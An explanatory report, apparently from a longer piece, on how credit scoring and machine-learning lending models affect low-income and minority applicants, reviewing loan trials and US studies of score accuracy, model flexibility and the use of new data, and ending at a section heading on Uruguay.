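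When a model excludes poorer applicants, how much they lose depends on whether the loans would have helped them. In South Africa the loans probably would have helped, at least over the following year. In the Philippines, the average applicant gained little from being selected for a loan, apart from being better able to cope with risk, for example by getting more help from family and friends in an emergency. Giving more loans to richer people is regressive in access to credit, but it could have little effect on wellbeing if the loans do little good.

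Some research suggests that the borrowers most likely to repay also gain most. *Opening the Black Box on the Impact of Inclusive Credit* (Nielsen, Spaven and colleagues, 2026), a review of 405 studies of lending to low-income people for CGAP, an organisation that researches financial inclusion, found that gains were concentrated among borrowers with business experience, control over the money and a realistic opportunity to invest it. Harm was concentrated among very poor people who borrowed repeatedly to cover everyday spending, first-time entrepreneurs who took large loans without other support, and households that suffered repeated shocks while on inflexible repayment schedules. If the people at risk of harm also default more often, refusing loans to likely defaulters would protect some of them.

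Yet Nielsen and colleagues advise lenders to consider both whether an applicant is likely to repay and whether they have an opportunity that could earn more than the loan costs.

*Big Loans to Small Businesses* (Bryan, Karlan and Osman, 2023) reports a trial with existing customers of Egypt's largest microlender. The lender offered some of them loans four times as large as their previous ones and the rest loans twice as large. After two and a half years, Innovation Growth Lab reports, average profits were 10% higher among those offered the larger loans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Profits rose substantially for the quarter of business owners who a model predicted would benefit most, but fell for poor performers. These customers had presumably repaid earlier loans, so a good repayment record didn't guarantee that a larger loan would help.

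### Low scores and low incomes

Applicants with low scores in these trials were not necessarily poor. The Nigerian app required a smartphone and a bank account, so many of the country's poorest people could not have applied. Most of the applicants in the analysis had finished secondary school or university. The estimated gain in wellbeing was larger for unemployed applicants than for employed ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

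The Philippine trial shows that credit scores and income can be only loosely related. Among marginal applicants, median household income was 17,800 pesos a month in the higher score band and 14,150, about a fifth less, in the lower one. Across both bands it was 17,245 pesos, close to the median for Manila and nearly twice the national median. The lender considered these applicants doubtful risks, but most were not poor by Philippine standards.

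The South African trial comes closest to a direct test by income. Karlan and Zinman split applicants by household income before the trial and found similar effects for richer and poorer applicants on a combined measure of work and income. Selected applicants from poorer households were 9 percentage points more likely to have someone self-employed in the household, compared with 2 points for the whole sample, but neither effect was statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers surveyed only 626 households, so they could have missed a sizeable difference between richer and poorer borrowers.

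## Why do credit scores say less about poorer applicants?

Credit scores are less accurate for poorer applicants because their credit files tend to be shorter and contain more past defaults, and possibly because their finances are harder to predict. More advanced models improve accuracy for both rich and poor applicants but leave most of the accuracy gap in place. How many loans poorer people lose as a result is less clear. In a detailed model of the US mortgage market, equally precise scores would raise approvals substantially for minority applicants but by less than one percentage point for low-income applicants.

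### Thin files and missed payments

A thin file is a credit record with few accounts or a short history. Some files are too thin for a scoring company to score. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) found that 9.8% of US adults had a credit record but no score in 2020, 5.9% because the record was out of date and 3.9% because it contained too little information. Another 2.7% had no record. The Federal Reserve's figure of 25 million thin files covers only people with a record but no score, so it leaves out people whose thin files can be scored.

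Older estimates of the number of people with no record were too high. The CFPB originally estimated that 11% of adults, or 26 million people, had no record in 2010, but its data left out files that contained only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts. The corrected figure is 5.8%. Kambara doesn't break the new estimates down by income.

Having little credit history (a "thin file") in itself lowers a person's score, according to *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. It also makes one missed payment lower the score more. Suppose half of all borrowers are reliable and miss 2% of their monthly payments, while the other half are unreliable and miss 6%. If a file shows 12 payments, all on time, there is a 38% chance that the borrower is unreliable. One missed payment among the 12 raises that chance to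 65%. With 60 payments on file, one missed payment raises it from 8% to only 20%.

A lender that relies on these figures is making the best use of the evidence. But about a third of the people who missed one payment out of 12 are reliable, and nothing in their files distinguishes them from the rest.

Predictors measured as proportions have a similar effect. One of the strongest predictors in Blattner and Nelson's default models was the share of a person's accounts that had ever been delinquent. One late account is 50% of a file with two accounts but 5% of a file with twenty. The unpaid debt may also be small. Bakker and colleagues found that young adults' serious delinquencies come most often from household bills, such as phone and electricity, that have gone to collections. The average balance was about $984.

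### How large is the accuracy gap?

Blattner and Nelson linked credit records for 50 million people, from the bureau TransUnion, to property deeds, data on mortgage lenders and a marketing database. The credit records cover 2009 to 2017 and include about 20 million approved and 27 million rejected mortgage applicants. They counted applicants as rejected if no new mortgage appeared within three quarters, so the rejected group includes some people who changed their minds.

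They classed applicants as low-income if the bureau's estimate of their income put them in the bottom quarter that year, and inferred minority status from names and addresses. They checked how well the VantageScore 3.0 credit score predicted which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line in the two years after applying.

The score's AUC was 0.787 for low-income applicants, 9% lower than the 0.868 for everyone else. It therefore ranked a defaulter as safer than a non-defaulter about 21% of the time if both had low incomes and 13% of the time if neither did. For minority applicants the AUC was 0.805, 7% lower than the 0.863 for others.

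Default on these other debts is only a rough guide to default on a mortgage. Among approved applicants, only 42% of those who fell seriously behind on another debt were also behind on their mortgage, and 65% of those behind on their mortgage had not fallen seriously behind on anything else. The gap therefore describes default in general better than it describes mortgage default.

The income measure also has a weakness, because the bureau keeps its formula for estimating income secret. If the formula draws on credit files, it may assign low incomes to people with thin files, which would exaggerate the link between low income and thin files. The estimates correlated strongly with the incomes borrowers reported on mortgage applications, but the researchers could check this only for approved loans.

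### Would a model tuned to poorer applicants do better?

A scoring model could be less accurate for poorer people because of how developers built it. Default might follow different patterns among the poor, and a single model fitted to everyone could miss those patterns. Low-income applicants are also outnumbered in the data, so fitting the model closely to everyone else can reduce total errors more than fitting it closely to them.

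Blattner and Nelson tested both possibilities by fitting their own models to about 365,000 mortgage applicants, 28% of them low-income, using 219 facts from each credit file. One model was XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees. When they fitted it to everyone at once, its AUC was 0.814 for low-income applicants and 0.891 for the rest. The gap hardly changed when they fitted separate models to the two groups (0.814 and 0.888) or gave the groups equal weight in a single model (0.812 and 0.888). Two other kinds of model gave similar results.

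Tuning did little because the separate models used mostly the same facts in much the same way. Credit files, at least, contained no distinctive pattern of low-income default that a separate model could detect.

XGBoost was still more accurate than the commercial score, VantageScore, for both groups. On the same test records, VantageScore's AUC was 0.744 for low-income applicants and 0.830 for others, a gap of 0.086. XGBoost's gap was slightly smaller, at 0.077, which fits Albanesi and Vamossy's finding that machine learning handles low-quality data better. But even XGBoost was less accurate for low-income applicants than VantageScore was for others. The comparison also favours XGBoost, because the researchers trained it on mortgage applicants to predict exactly the outcome they tested.

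### What the files contain

The main problem may be the data rather than the model. VantageScore's AUC was 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. It was also 0.72 for people who had once fallen 90 days behind, compared with 0.82 for people with no past default.

Low-income applicants were more likely to have both problems. Blattner and Nelson called a file thin if it had fewer than nine accounts over the person's lifetime or less than ten years of history. By that definition, 69% of low-income applicants had thin files, compared with about a third of other applicants. The table leaves out applicants with only milder late payments.

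| Credit file | Share of low-income applicants | Share of other applicants | AUC, low-income | AUC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, no past default | 25.2% | 15.1% | 0.764 | 0.845 |
| Thin, 90 or more days late in the past | 35.7% | 13.5% | 0.669 | 0.688 |
| Thick without a mortgage, no past default | 3.7% | 9.3% | 0.725 | 0.830 |
| Thick without a mortgage, 90 or more days late in the past | 13.4% | 12.0% | 0.699 | 0.711 |
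| Thick with a mortgage, no past default | 3.4% | 22.4% | 0.815 | 0.813 |
| Thick with a mortgage, 90 or more days late in the past | 4.6% | 10.4% | 0.730 | 0.749 |

Differences in the types of credit file people have account for 53% of the accuracy gap by income and 46% of the gap by minority status. This rough calculation suggests that about half of each gap comes from how much usable history the files contain. Among applicants with a long, clean record that included a mortgage, the score was as accurate for low-income people as for others, but only 3.4% of low-income applicants had such a record.

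The other half of the gap remains when comparing people with similar files, and most of it is among people who have never defaulted. Thin files alone can't explain this, because the score was very accurate for better-off applicants with thin, clean files but much less accurate for low-income applicants with the same kind of file. Some other factor makes poorer people's first defaults harder to predict.

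Poorer people may have debts that the main bureaus don't record. But when Blattner and Nelson added payday loan records from a specialist bureau to their models, the gap in accuracy did not shrink. Another explanation may be that poorer people's incomes are less stable. Earlier research found that recessions hit the earnings of low-income workers harder, and low-income applicants with clean files were more likely to default for the first time.

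In a June 2021 revision of their paper, Blattner and Nelson attribute this part of the gap to irreducible error, the error that would remain even if a model made perfect use of the available information. If people default because they lose their jobs a year after applying, steadier incomes would reduce this error, but a longer credit history may not help much.

More recent data cast doubt on how much thin files matter. Bakker and colleagues found that 93% of people from the poorest fifth of families have a credit file by age 30, compared with 91% of the whole population. People from different backgrounds also open accounts at similar rates. Differences in the age and type of a person's first account explained almost none of the gap in average scores between people from richer and poorer families, while late payments explained about two-thirds of it.

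The two studies are compatible, since a group's scores can be low for one reason and inaccurate for another. The studies also define poverty differently. Bakker and colleagues compare people of the same age by their parents' income, while Blattner and Nelson compare mortgage applicants of all ages by their own. Some of the low-income applicants in the second study may therefore have thin files simply because they are young.

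But the newer study also suggests that scores are too generous, on average, to people from poor families. Among people with a score of 650, 54% of those from the poorest fifth of families fell seriously behind within four years, compared with 43% of those from the richest fifth. In simulations by Blattner and Nelson, noise alone produced a similar pattern when one group was riskier than the other, so the gap doesn't require a biased formula. A more accurate score would probably identify more of the reliable people from poor families, but it would lower the scores of many others from those families.

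### How precision changes approvals

A score is precise if it closely follows true creditworthiness within a group. To see how precision affects approvals, let A be an applicant's true creditworthiness. Within a group, A follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1. The lender can't observe A, so it uses S, its best estimate given the applicant's file:

A = S + ε

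Here ε is the part of creditworthiness that the file doesn't show. It averages zero and is unrelated to S, so the variances of S and ε add up to the variance of A, which is 1. If R is the standard deviation of S, then R² is the share of the variation in creditworthiness that the lender can detect. R ranges from 0, where everyone in the group gets the same estimate, μ, to 1, where every estimate is exactly right.

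The lender approves anyone whose S is above a cut-off, c. Since S has mean μ and standard deviation R, the approved share is

P(S > c) = 1 − Φ((c − μ)/R)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, uses a model of this kind to show why imprecision hurts good applicants from a riskier group. Someone with true creditworthiness a receives, on average, an estimate of

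(1 − R²)μ + R²a

The less the lender knows about an applicant, the closer its estimate is to the group average. Suppose an applicant has a = 1.5 in a group with μ = 0, and the cut-off is 0.5. If R is 0.5, the average estimate for such a person is 0.375, which is too low for approval. If R is 0.8, it is 0.96, which is high enough. This can happen even if the lender doesn't know which group the applicant belongs to, as long as the financial facts it uses, such as income and debt, differ between the groups.

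In the table, the same cut-off applies to a poorer group (μ = 0) and a richer group (μ = 1). "Good applicants" are those whose true creditworthiness is above the cut-off.

| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer group: share approved | 15.9% | 26.6% |
| Richer group: share approved | 84.1% | 73.4% |
| Poorer group: share of good applicants approved | 32% | 64% |
| Richer group: share of good applicants approved | 91% | 90% |

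When precision rises for both groups, the gap in approvals falls from 68 percentage points to 47. The lender finds twice as many of the good applicants in the poorer group. The richer group gets fewer approvals, but almost all of the people who lose approval were below the cut-off all along and had benefited from looking like the average member of their group.

If precision rises only for the richer group, the lender still refuses 68% of the good applicants in the poorer group. The gap in approvals shrinks to about 58 points because fewer richer people get loans, so a narrower gap does not prove that poorer applicants have gained.

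These results depend on a fairly strict cut-off. With a looser cut-off of c = −0.5, raising R from 0.5 to 0.8 would cut approvals in the poorer group from 84.1% to 73.4%. US mortgage lending looks more like the strict case for poorer people, since lenders in Blattner and Nelson's data approved 36% of low-income applicants and 53% of others.

### Equal precision still leaves a gap

Even when the lender's estimates are equally precise for both groups, it approves good applicants from the poorer group less often. At R = 0.5, the lender approves 32% of them, compared with 91% of good applicants from the richer group.

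Reich found the same kind of difference in a simulation with real financial data. The data came from a US Census Bureau survey that recorded whether people said they had been able to pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills. A simple statistical model predicted the 2016 answers from people's total assets, total debt and monthly income two years earlier. The model did not use education, but Reich then compared people who had studied beyond high school with those who hadn't. About 93% of the more educated group had paid their bills, compared with 89% of the less educated group.

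At every cut-off, the model had a higher true positive rate for more educated people. Its mistakes also favoured this group, which was already better off. Its false positive rate was higher for them, so among people who failed to pay, the more educated were more likely to pass.

This simulation is only indirect evidence about lending to the poor, because education is not the same as income and people may pay for rent and electricity before a credit card bill. But it shows that a model can favour a better-off group while using only financial facts that most people would consider fair to use.

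Reich also proves that equal accuracy is not enough to equalise true positive rates. Applicants who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups only if the riskier group's share of approvals exceeds its share of the people who would repay, or the lender's decisions are more accurate for that group. Lenders are far from meeting the second condition, because credit scores are currently less accurate for low-income applicants. Meeting it would probably require collecting new data about them.

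### What equal precision would do for mortgage applicants

Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender to estimate how many approvals depend on precision. The lender sees a credit score and a second signal that stands for everything else it knows, such as the applicant's income and the loan's size relative to the home's value. Each signal equals the applicant's true risk plus noise. The lender knows how noisy each signal is for each group, gives more weight to the more precise one, and approves applicants above a break-even point.

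To fit the model, the researchers needed the default rate of marginal borrowers. They estimated it from the timing of bank inspections under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend in lower-income areas. Banks relax their standards shortly before an inspection. If a bank makes ten extra loans then and has three extra defaults, its marginal borrowers default 30% of the time. The lender must be good at telling risks apart if this rate is far above the average borrower's, and its information is of little use if the two rates are similar.

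The researchers then changed the model to make scores equally precise for minority and non-minority applicants, and for low-income and higher-income applicants. They report that equal precision removes about half of the disparities in approvals and in lending mistakes, which is a fair summary for minority applicants but not for low-income ones.

| | Minority, actual precision | Minority, equal precision | Low-income, actual precision | Low-income, equal precision |
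|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 45.4% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Approval gap with other applicants, in percentage points | 17.1 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 17.0 |
| Rate of wrongful refusals | 9.7% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 8.6% |
| Rate of wrongful approvals | 14.1% | 5.1% | 9.9% | 5.5% |

A refusal is wrongful here if the lender would have approved the applicant had it known their true chance of default. For low-income applicants, more precise scores mainly prevented wrongful approvals, and wrongful refusals became more common. One likely reason is that there was less noise to remove. In the model, the standard deviation of the noise in minority applicants' scores is 2.2 times that in other applicants' scores, while the ratio for low-income applicants is only about 1.2.

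The low-income estimates are also much less certain. Inspections had a weaker effect on lending to low-income borrowers, so the researchers advise more caution about these results. They estimate a 13.8% default rate for marginal low-income borrowers, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 29%. The benefit of equal precision could therefore be larger or smaller than the table shows. The model also omits interest rates, so it doesn't capture any gain from cheaper loans.

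Lenders' other information about applicants makes up for some of the noise in low-income applicants' scores. When the researchers removed that information from the model and left only the credit score, wrongful refusals rose from 6.2% to 12.6% for low-income applicants, but only from 3.2% to 3.7% for higher-income applicants. A lender that moved to fully automatic decisions by credit score alone would therefore make many more mistakes about poorer applicants, even if the score stayed the same.

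## Who wins and who loses when a more accurate model replaces a simpler one?

When a lender switches to a more flexible model without collecting new data, some borrowers look safer and others look riskier. In a study of US mortgages, White and Asian borrowers gained most often, while in a study of all consumer credit, low-income people moved up the rankings. The new models in the two studies replaced different scores and covered different borrowers, and only the second study grouped people by income.

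### Why a better model makes some people look riskier

Fuster and colleagues start from a general property of prediction. A lender can fit a simple model, such as a straight line, or a flexible one that can follow a straight line but can also bend. Suppose the lender fits both to the same past loans, making the squared errors as small as possible. If u is the change in a borrower's predicted risk when the lender switches, then

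new prediction = old prediction + u

The average of u is zero, because both models match the overall default rate. It is also uncorrelated with the old prediction, since otherwise the lender could have improved the old model just by stretching or shrinking its predictions. The variances therefore add up:

Var(new) = Var(old) + Var(u)

The flexible model's predictions have the same average as the simpler model's but are more spread out. Unless the two models give everyone the same estimate, some people's estimated risk must rise and others' must fall.

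Who loses depends on the shape of the new model's curve. In Fuster and colleagues' example, a convex curve, which gets steeper as it rises, replaces a straight line. Suppose a lender has 200 borrowers and knows only x, each borrower's level of debt compared with the average. The true chance of default, in percent, is 10 + 4x + x². The straight line that best fits these borrowers is 12.5 + 4x.

| x | Risk by the straight line | Risk by the curve | Borrowers in group A | Borrowers in group B |
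|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.5% | 6% | 10 | 40 |
| −1 | 8.5% | 7% | 40 | 10 |
| 1 | 16.5% | 15% | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 22% | 10 | 40 |

Both groups have the same average debt, but debt varies more in group B. The straight line predicts an average risk of 12.5% for each group. The curve lowers the average to 11.6% for group A and raises it to 13.4% for group B. It rates 80% of borrowers in group A as safer than the line did, compared with 20% in group B. The curve's estimates are correct, so the people who lose had been benefiting from the line's mistakes. If risk followed a curve that flattened out instead, people at the extremes would look safer and group B would gain.

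A group can look riskier on average and still get more loans, depending on the cut-off. At a cut-off of 16%, a lender using the straight line approves 50 people in each group, while one using the curve approves 90 in group A and 60 in group B. At 21%, a lender using the line approves everyone, while one using the curve rejects 10 people in group A and 40 in group B.

### Real patterns or a stand-in for race?

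In the example so far, the curve helps because risk really does depend on debt in that way, whichever group a person belongs to. Fuster and colleagues call this channel flexibility. A flexible model can also improve its predictions by working out, from the facts it may use, a trait that it may not use. They call this triangulation. In symbols, the two cases are

flexibility: y = P(x) + ε

triangulation: y = βx + γg + ε

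Here y is default, P is a curve, g is the group and ε is chance. In the triangulation case, the true effect of x is linear, but one group is riskier at every value of x.

In another case, the same 200 borrowers have a true risk of 10 + 4x in group A and 15 + 4x in group B, and the lender can't use group membership. The best straight line is again 12.5 + 4x, because knowing whether x is high or low doesn't help the lender guess the group. But 40 of the 50 people at each extreme of x belong to group B, so a flexible model can use how extreme x is as a clue to group membership. It predicts 6%, 7%, 15% and 22%, as before.

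The predictions are the same, but many are now wrong for individuals. A member of group A with x = 2 has a true risk of 18%, but the model predicts 22% because they resemble members of group B. A member of group B with x = 1 has a true risk of 19%, but the model predicts 15%.

One way to tell the two cases apart is to add group membership to the simple model. In the triangulation version, this would make the straight line exactly right, so a curve could not improve on it. If adding group membership achieves only a small part of the curve's improvement, most of that improvement must come from real patterns in the permitted data.

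### US mortgages, 2009 to 2013

Fuster and colleagues linked two databases to get the race, income, credit score, loan terms and repayment record for 9.4 million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell 90 or more days behind within three years, which happened to about 0.7% of loans. They fitted the models to 70% of the data and tested them on the rest.

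The simpler model was a logit, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability. The researchers made it somewhat flexible by sorting credit scores, incomes and loan-to-value ratios into narrow bands with separate weights. The more flexible model was a random forest. Both models used the same facts, which did not include race.

The random forest had only a slightly higher AUC, 0.863 against 0.857. Its R², the share of the variation in default that a model explains, was 14% higher, but from a very low base of about 0.03.

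The improvement was small, but it affected racial groups differently. According to a VoxEU column about the 2018 draft, about 65% of White and Asian borrowers looked safer under the random forest, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. The published paper confirms the pattern.

To measure how much race and the random forest each improved accuracy, Fuster and colleagues first added race to the logit, then switched to a random forest that also used race. Adding race accounted for less than 10% of the total improvement on every measure. When they reversed the order, race accounted for as much as 23% on one measure, though usually much less. The forest predicted whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic slightly better than the logit did (an AUC of 0.753 against 0.749), but this ability added little to its predictions of default.

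These percentages are shares of the gain in accuracy, not of the gap between groups. Because minority borrowers make up a small part of the data, triangulation could matter more for them than for overall accuracy. However, the published paper also attributes the wider differences in interest rates mainly to flexibility. Barring a model from using race, or close stand-ins for it, would therefore leave most of the effect in place.

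### What happens to approvals and interest rates

A change in estimated risk matters to borrowers only if lenders act on it. Fuster and colleagues built a model of competing lenders in which the value of a loan is

NPV = [(1 − P)(1 + R)L + P × L̃]/(1 + ρ) − L

L is the size of the loan, R is the interest rate, P is the chance of default, L̃ is what the lender recovers after a default and ρ is the lender's cost of money. Competition pushes the interest rate down until NPV is zero. If a borrower defaults on a $100,000 loan for a $125,000 home, the researchers assume the lender recovers 75% of the home's value, minus 10% of the loan, or $83,750. With a 4% cost of money, the lender charges 5.1% to a borrower with a 5% chance of default and 6.3% to one with a 10% chance.

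A higher rate also makes default more likely. For some borrowers, no rate lets the lender break even, so it refuses them. To estimate how much higher rates increase default, the researchers had to account for lenders already charging riskier people more. They used only fully documented loans of the kind that the government-sponsored mortgage companies buy. They also reduced the effect they found in the data, because according to earlier research it was about 1.7 times the true one.

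In the table, rates are in percentage points above or below the market average, and the spread is the standard deviation of rates within the group.

| | Approved: logit | Approved: forest | Average rate: logit | Average rate: forest | Spread: logit | Spread: forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −0.108 | −0.123 | 0.274 | 0.322 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −0.083 | −0.090 | 0.296 | 0.356 |
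| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −0.031 | −0.008 | 0.333 | 0.414 |
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 0.022 | 0.060 | 0.365 | 0.461 |

The random forest raised approvals in every group, most of all among Black borrowers, but it also widened the differences in interest rates. The average rate rose by 0.038 percentage points for Black borrowers and fell by 0.007 points for White borrowers. On a $200,000 mortgage, the average Black borrower would pay about $76 more a year and the average White borrower about $14 less.

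Much of the increase in the average rate for Black and Hispanic borrowers seems to come from new approvals. Among those the lender would approve under both models, the average rate rose by only about 0.01 points. Those approved under only one model paid about 0.7 to 1 point more than the market average, so approving more of them raised the group's average. Someone who gets an expensive mortgage instead of a refusal may well be better off.

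The wider spread of rates affects individual borrowers more than the change in average rates does. On a $200,000 loan, a Black borrower whose rate is one standard deviation above the group's average would pay about $190 more a year because of the wider spread alone. One whose rate is equally far below the average would save the same amount.

Everyone in the data had received a mortgage. The approval rates therefore show how many of these borrowers the simulated lender would accept, but not what would happen to applicants whom real lenders had refused, many of whom would have been poorer.

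The study also provides little evidence about income. Both models use applicants' income, but the results compare only racial groups. The mathematics applies to any two groups, so poorer borrowers would lose if their finances varied more than those of richer borrowers and risk rose faster and faster at the extremes. The racial results can't show whether either condition holds.

### A commercial score against a machine-learning model

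Albanesi and Vamossy compared income groups using Experian credit bureau records for a nationally representative panel of a million households. They tested their predictions on 26 million quarterly records from 2006 to 2016. Their model combines a neural network with gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost. They compared it with a widely used commercial score that predicts the same outcome.

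The model was more accurate for every group, and the improvement was largest for people in the bottom fifth by estimated income.

| AUC | Commercial score | Machine-learning model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth by income | 0.735 | 0.855 | 0.120 |
| Everyone else | 0.867 | 0.908 | 0.041 |
| Under 30 | 0.824 | 0.881 | 0.057 |
| 30 and over | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.048 |
| Minority | 0.802 | 0.881 | 0.079 |
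| Not minority | 0.864 | 0.910 | 0.046 |

The accuracy gap by income shrank by more than half, from 0.132 to 0.053. This is a much better result for poorer people than the small narrowing Blattner and Nelson found.

A likely reason is that the commercial score puts too much weight on facts that count against people with thin files. Length of credit history explains 15% of the variation in commercial scores, according to the industry, but only 8% of the variation in the model's rankings. New credit explains 10% of the variation in the scores and 5% in the rankings, while amounts owed explain 30% and 49%. In these data, 93% of the bottom income fifth had thin files, compared with 39% of everyone else. Albanesi and Vamossy calculated that if the poorest fifth had the same mix of thin and thick files as other people, the commercial score's AUC for them would rise by 0.040, while the model's would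 hardly change.

The commercial score and the model put 41% of people in different risk bands. Each band holds the same share of people under both, so each person who moves up displaces someone else. The last column below combines the paper's figures on how many people move and how often they default.

| Band by commercial score | Model places higher | Model places lower | Default rate in the score's band | Default rate in the model's band |
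|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep subprime | 55% | – | 68% | 93% |
| Subprime | 33% | 15% | 44% | 44% |
| Near-prime | 30% | 40% | 22% | 16% |
| Prime | 16% | 17% | 6% | 5% |
| Superprime | – | 26% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Later defaults suggest the model was usually right. Among people with near-prime scores, 35% of those the model moved down to subprime later defaulted, compared with 7% of those it moved up to prime. A lender relying on the commercial score would have treated them all alike. But the model moved more near-prime people down than up, so correcting the score's mistakes would hurt many people close to a lender's cut-off.

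### Which low-income people move up?

On average, people in the bottom income fifth gained 4.5 percentiles relative to everyone else, equivalent to about 25 points on the commercial score. A random ranking would also raise the average rank of a group that usually comes near the bottom, so this gain alone doesn't show that the model is better. Which members of the group rose matters more. Albanesi and Vamossy's regression implies the following average changes, in percentiles.

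| | Did not default | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom fifth by income | +6.1 | −0.7 |
| Everyone else | 0.0 | −6.3 |

Low-income people who avoided default rose in rank, mainly at the expense of better-off people who went on to default. Low-income defaulters' own rank barely changed. The paper's text describes them as losing 7 percentiles, but that figure is how far they fell relative to low-income people who didn't default.

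This is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that accuracy alone favours the better-off, but it is about how borrowers rank rather than the loans they get. Non-prime borrowers rose by about 3 percentiles on average, and prime borrowers fell by about 2. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because people near the bottom of one ranking tend to rise in any other. Low-income borrowers who already had prime scores did not gain on average, so a lender that accepts only prime applicants would see little improvement among its existing low-income customers.

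### Two models fitted to the same files

Albanesi and Vamossy fitted a new model for every quarter, but they don't know when developers last fitted the commercial score or which facts it uses. Scoring companies may also restrict their formulas so that consumers can understand them, for example by ensuring that a score never falls when someone's record improves. Albanesi and Vamossy's models had no such restrictions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from fresher data or fewer restrictions rather than from a more flexible type of model.

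Meursault and colleagues come closer to changing only the model. They took a random sample of credit files from the bureau Equifax for 2000 to 2021 and fitted a logistic regression and an XGBoost model. The logistic regression was the same kind of model as the logit in the mortgage study, with the inputs sorted into bands. They fitted each model to two years of data, left a two-year gap and tested it on the following two years. They did this eight times, moving forward two years each time.

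According to the Philadelphia Fed's summary and the 2025 journal version, the better model helped in both low- and moderate-income (LMI) areas and other areas, but did not close the gap between them. When the same cut-off applied to everyone, creditworthy people in LMI areas were about 6 percentage points less likely than those elsewhere to be classified as good risks.

The comparison is between neighbourhoods, so it could miss a change in the gap between rich and poor individuals. The researchers also studied separate cut-offs for LMI areas, which change lending policy rather than the model.

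*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes a 2021 study that found that, on a large UK credit dataset, machine-learning models were more accurate than logistic scorecards and did not systematically worsen fairness across groups.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the new model replaced. In the mortgage study, both models took the borrower's commercial credit score as an input. If that score underrates people with short credit files, the random forest can correct it only by using data on the borrower's income and the loan. Albanesi and Vamossy used the credit files behind the score, so they could correct its mistakes directly. Their model improved AUC by about 0.05, nearly eight times the random forest's improvement over an already fairly flexible logit.

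The choice of benchmark also helps explain why Meursault and colleagues found no narrowing. Their simpler model was new, used the same files as XGBoost and didn't have a commercial score's restrictions, so it may already have corrected some of the weaknesses that hurt low-income people in Albanesi and Vamossy's comparison.

Meursault and colleagues also excluded people already in default, as lenders normally do when building a default model, while Albanesi and Vamossy kept them in. In the Experian data, 7.8% of people were already 90 or more days late on a debt, and 18.4% were that late at some point in the following two years. People already in default could therefore account for up to about two-fifths of the defaults the model had to predict. Predicting that they will still be behind next quarter is easier than predicting a first default, and less useful to a lender deciding on marginal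 applicants. Low-income people were more likely to have a delinquency on their files, so including people already in default may also have inflated the improvement for them.

Mortgage borrowers are also unusual. Fewer than 1% of loans in the mortgage study defaulted, and many people who struggle to get a credit card never own a home. Albanesi and Vamossy checked how much this mattered by matching some of their records to federal mortgage data that include each borrower's race. People with mortgages fell about 5 percentiles on average, because the model rewards a varied mix of loans less.

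In that mortgage sample, Black and Hispanic borrowers fell 1.1 percentiles further than others, so the racial effect among mortgage borrowers runs in the same direction in both studies. In the full sample, by contrast, people in mostly Black and Hispanic ZIP codes rose by 1 percentile relative to everyone else. Low-income borrowers in the mortgage sample, however, gained 3 percentiles relative to better-off ones.

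This makes it risky to treat Fuster and colleagues' result as evidence that accurate scoring is regressive. It also limits what we can conclude from the income result, because low-income people with mortgages gained only relative to other mortgage borrowers and fell by almost 3 percentiles relative to the whole population.

The studies also measure different kinds of gain. Albanesi and Vamossy measure rank, so one person can rise only if someone else falls. Fuster and colleagues measure the estimated chance of default, which can fall for most people in every group if it rises sharply for the rest. Interest rates depend on that chance rather than on rank. Albanesi and Vamossy have no data on interest rates, so they can't tell whether low-income people who moved up would have paid lower rates.

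One estimate of the benefit of a better risk band assumes that lenders keep their current terms. Adjusted for age and place, 17% of subprime credit card applicants open a card soon after applying, compared with 30% of near-prime applicants. For mortgages, the figures are 3% and 6%. Someone who moves from subprime to near-prime would have nearly twice the chance of getting a loan, assuming that applicants in the two bands don't differ in other ways that lenders consider.

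Lenders would probably change their terms once they saw how borrowers in the new bands repaid. Under the machine-learning model, the default rate in the near-prime band would be 16% instead of 22%, so lenders could afford to offer that band better terms. In the deep subprime band it would be 93% instead of 68%, and few lenders would approve anyone there. The low-income people who moved out of that band would gain more than estimated under fixed terms, while those left in it could lose what little access to credit they had.

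## Who gains when lenders can see more data about applicants?

New data help people who are safer than their credit files suggest, and those people are often not the poorest. In US tests, adding bank-account records to credit files improved predictions for low-income applicants but lowered their approval rate, while better-off applicants gained approvals. Removing data can also hurt poorer people. When Chile deleted the default records of about a fifth of its adults, total borrowing fell, proportionally more among lower-income borrowers.

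### What the new data contain

Some credit bureaus record only missed payments. In their records, someone who has repaid ten loans on time looks the same as someone who has never borrowed. "Positive" data, such as on-time payments and the share of a credit limit in use, let lenders tell the two apart.

US credit files already include positive data, so lenders there are turning to cash-flow data (the deposits, withdrawals and balances in an applicant's bank accounts). Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, built 1,976 measures from such records, including monthly income, days with a negative balance and the ratio of regular debt payments to income. Other lenders use phone records, purchases through apps and "digital footprints", such as an applicant's type of phone and email provider.

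Extra data, like a more flexible model, raise some people's estimated risk and lower others'. They can also let a lender score people who have no usable credit file but have left some other kind of record.

### On-time payments in Uruguay

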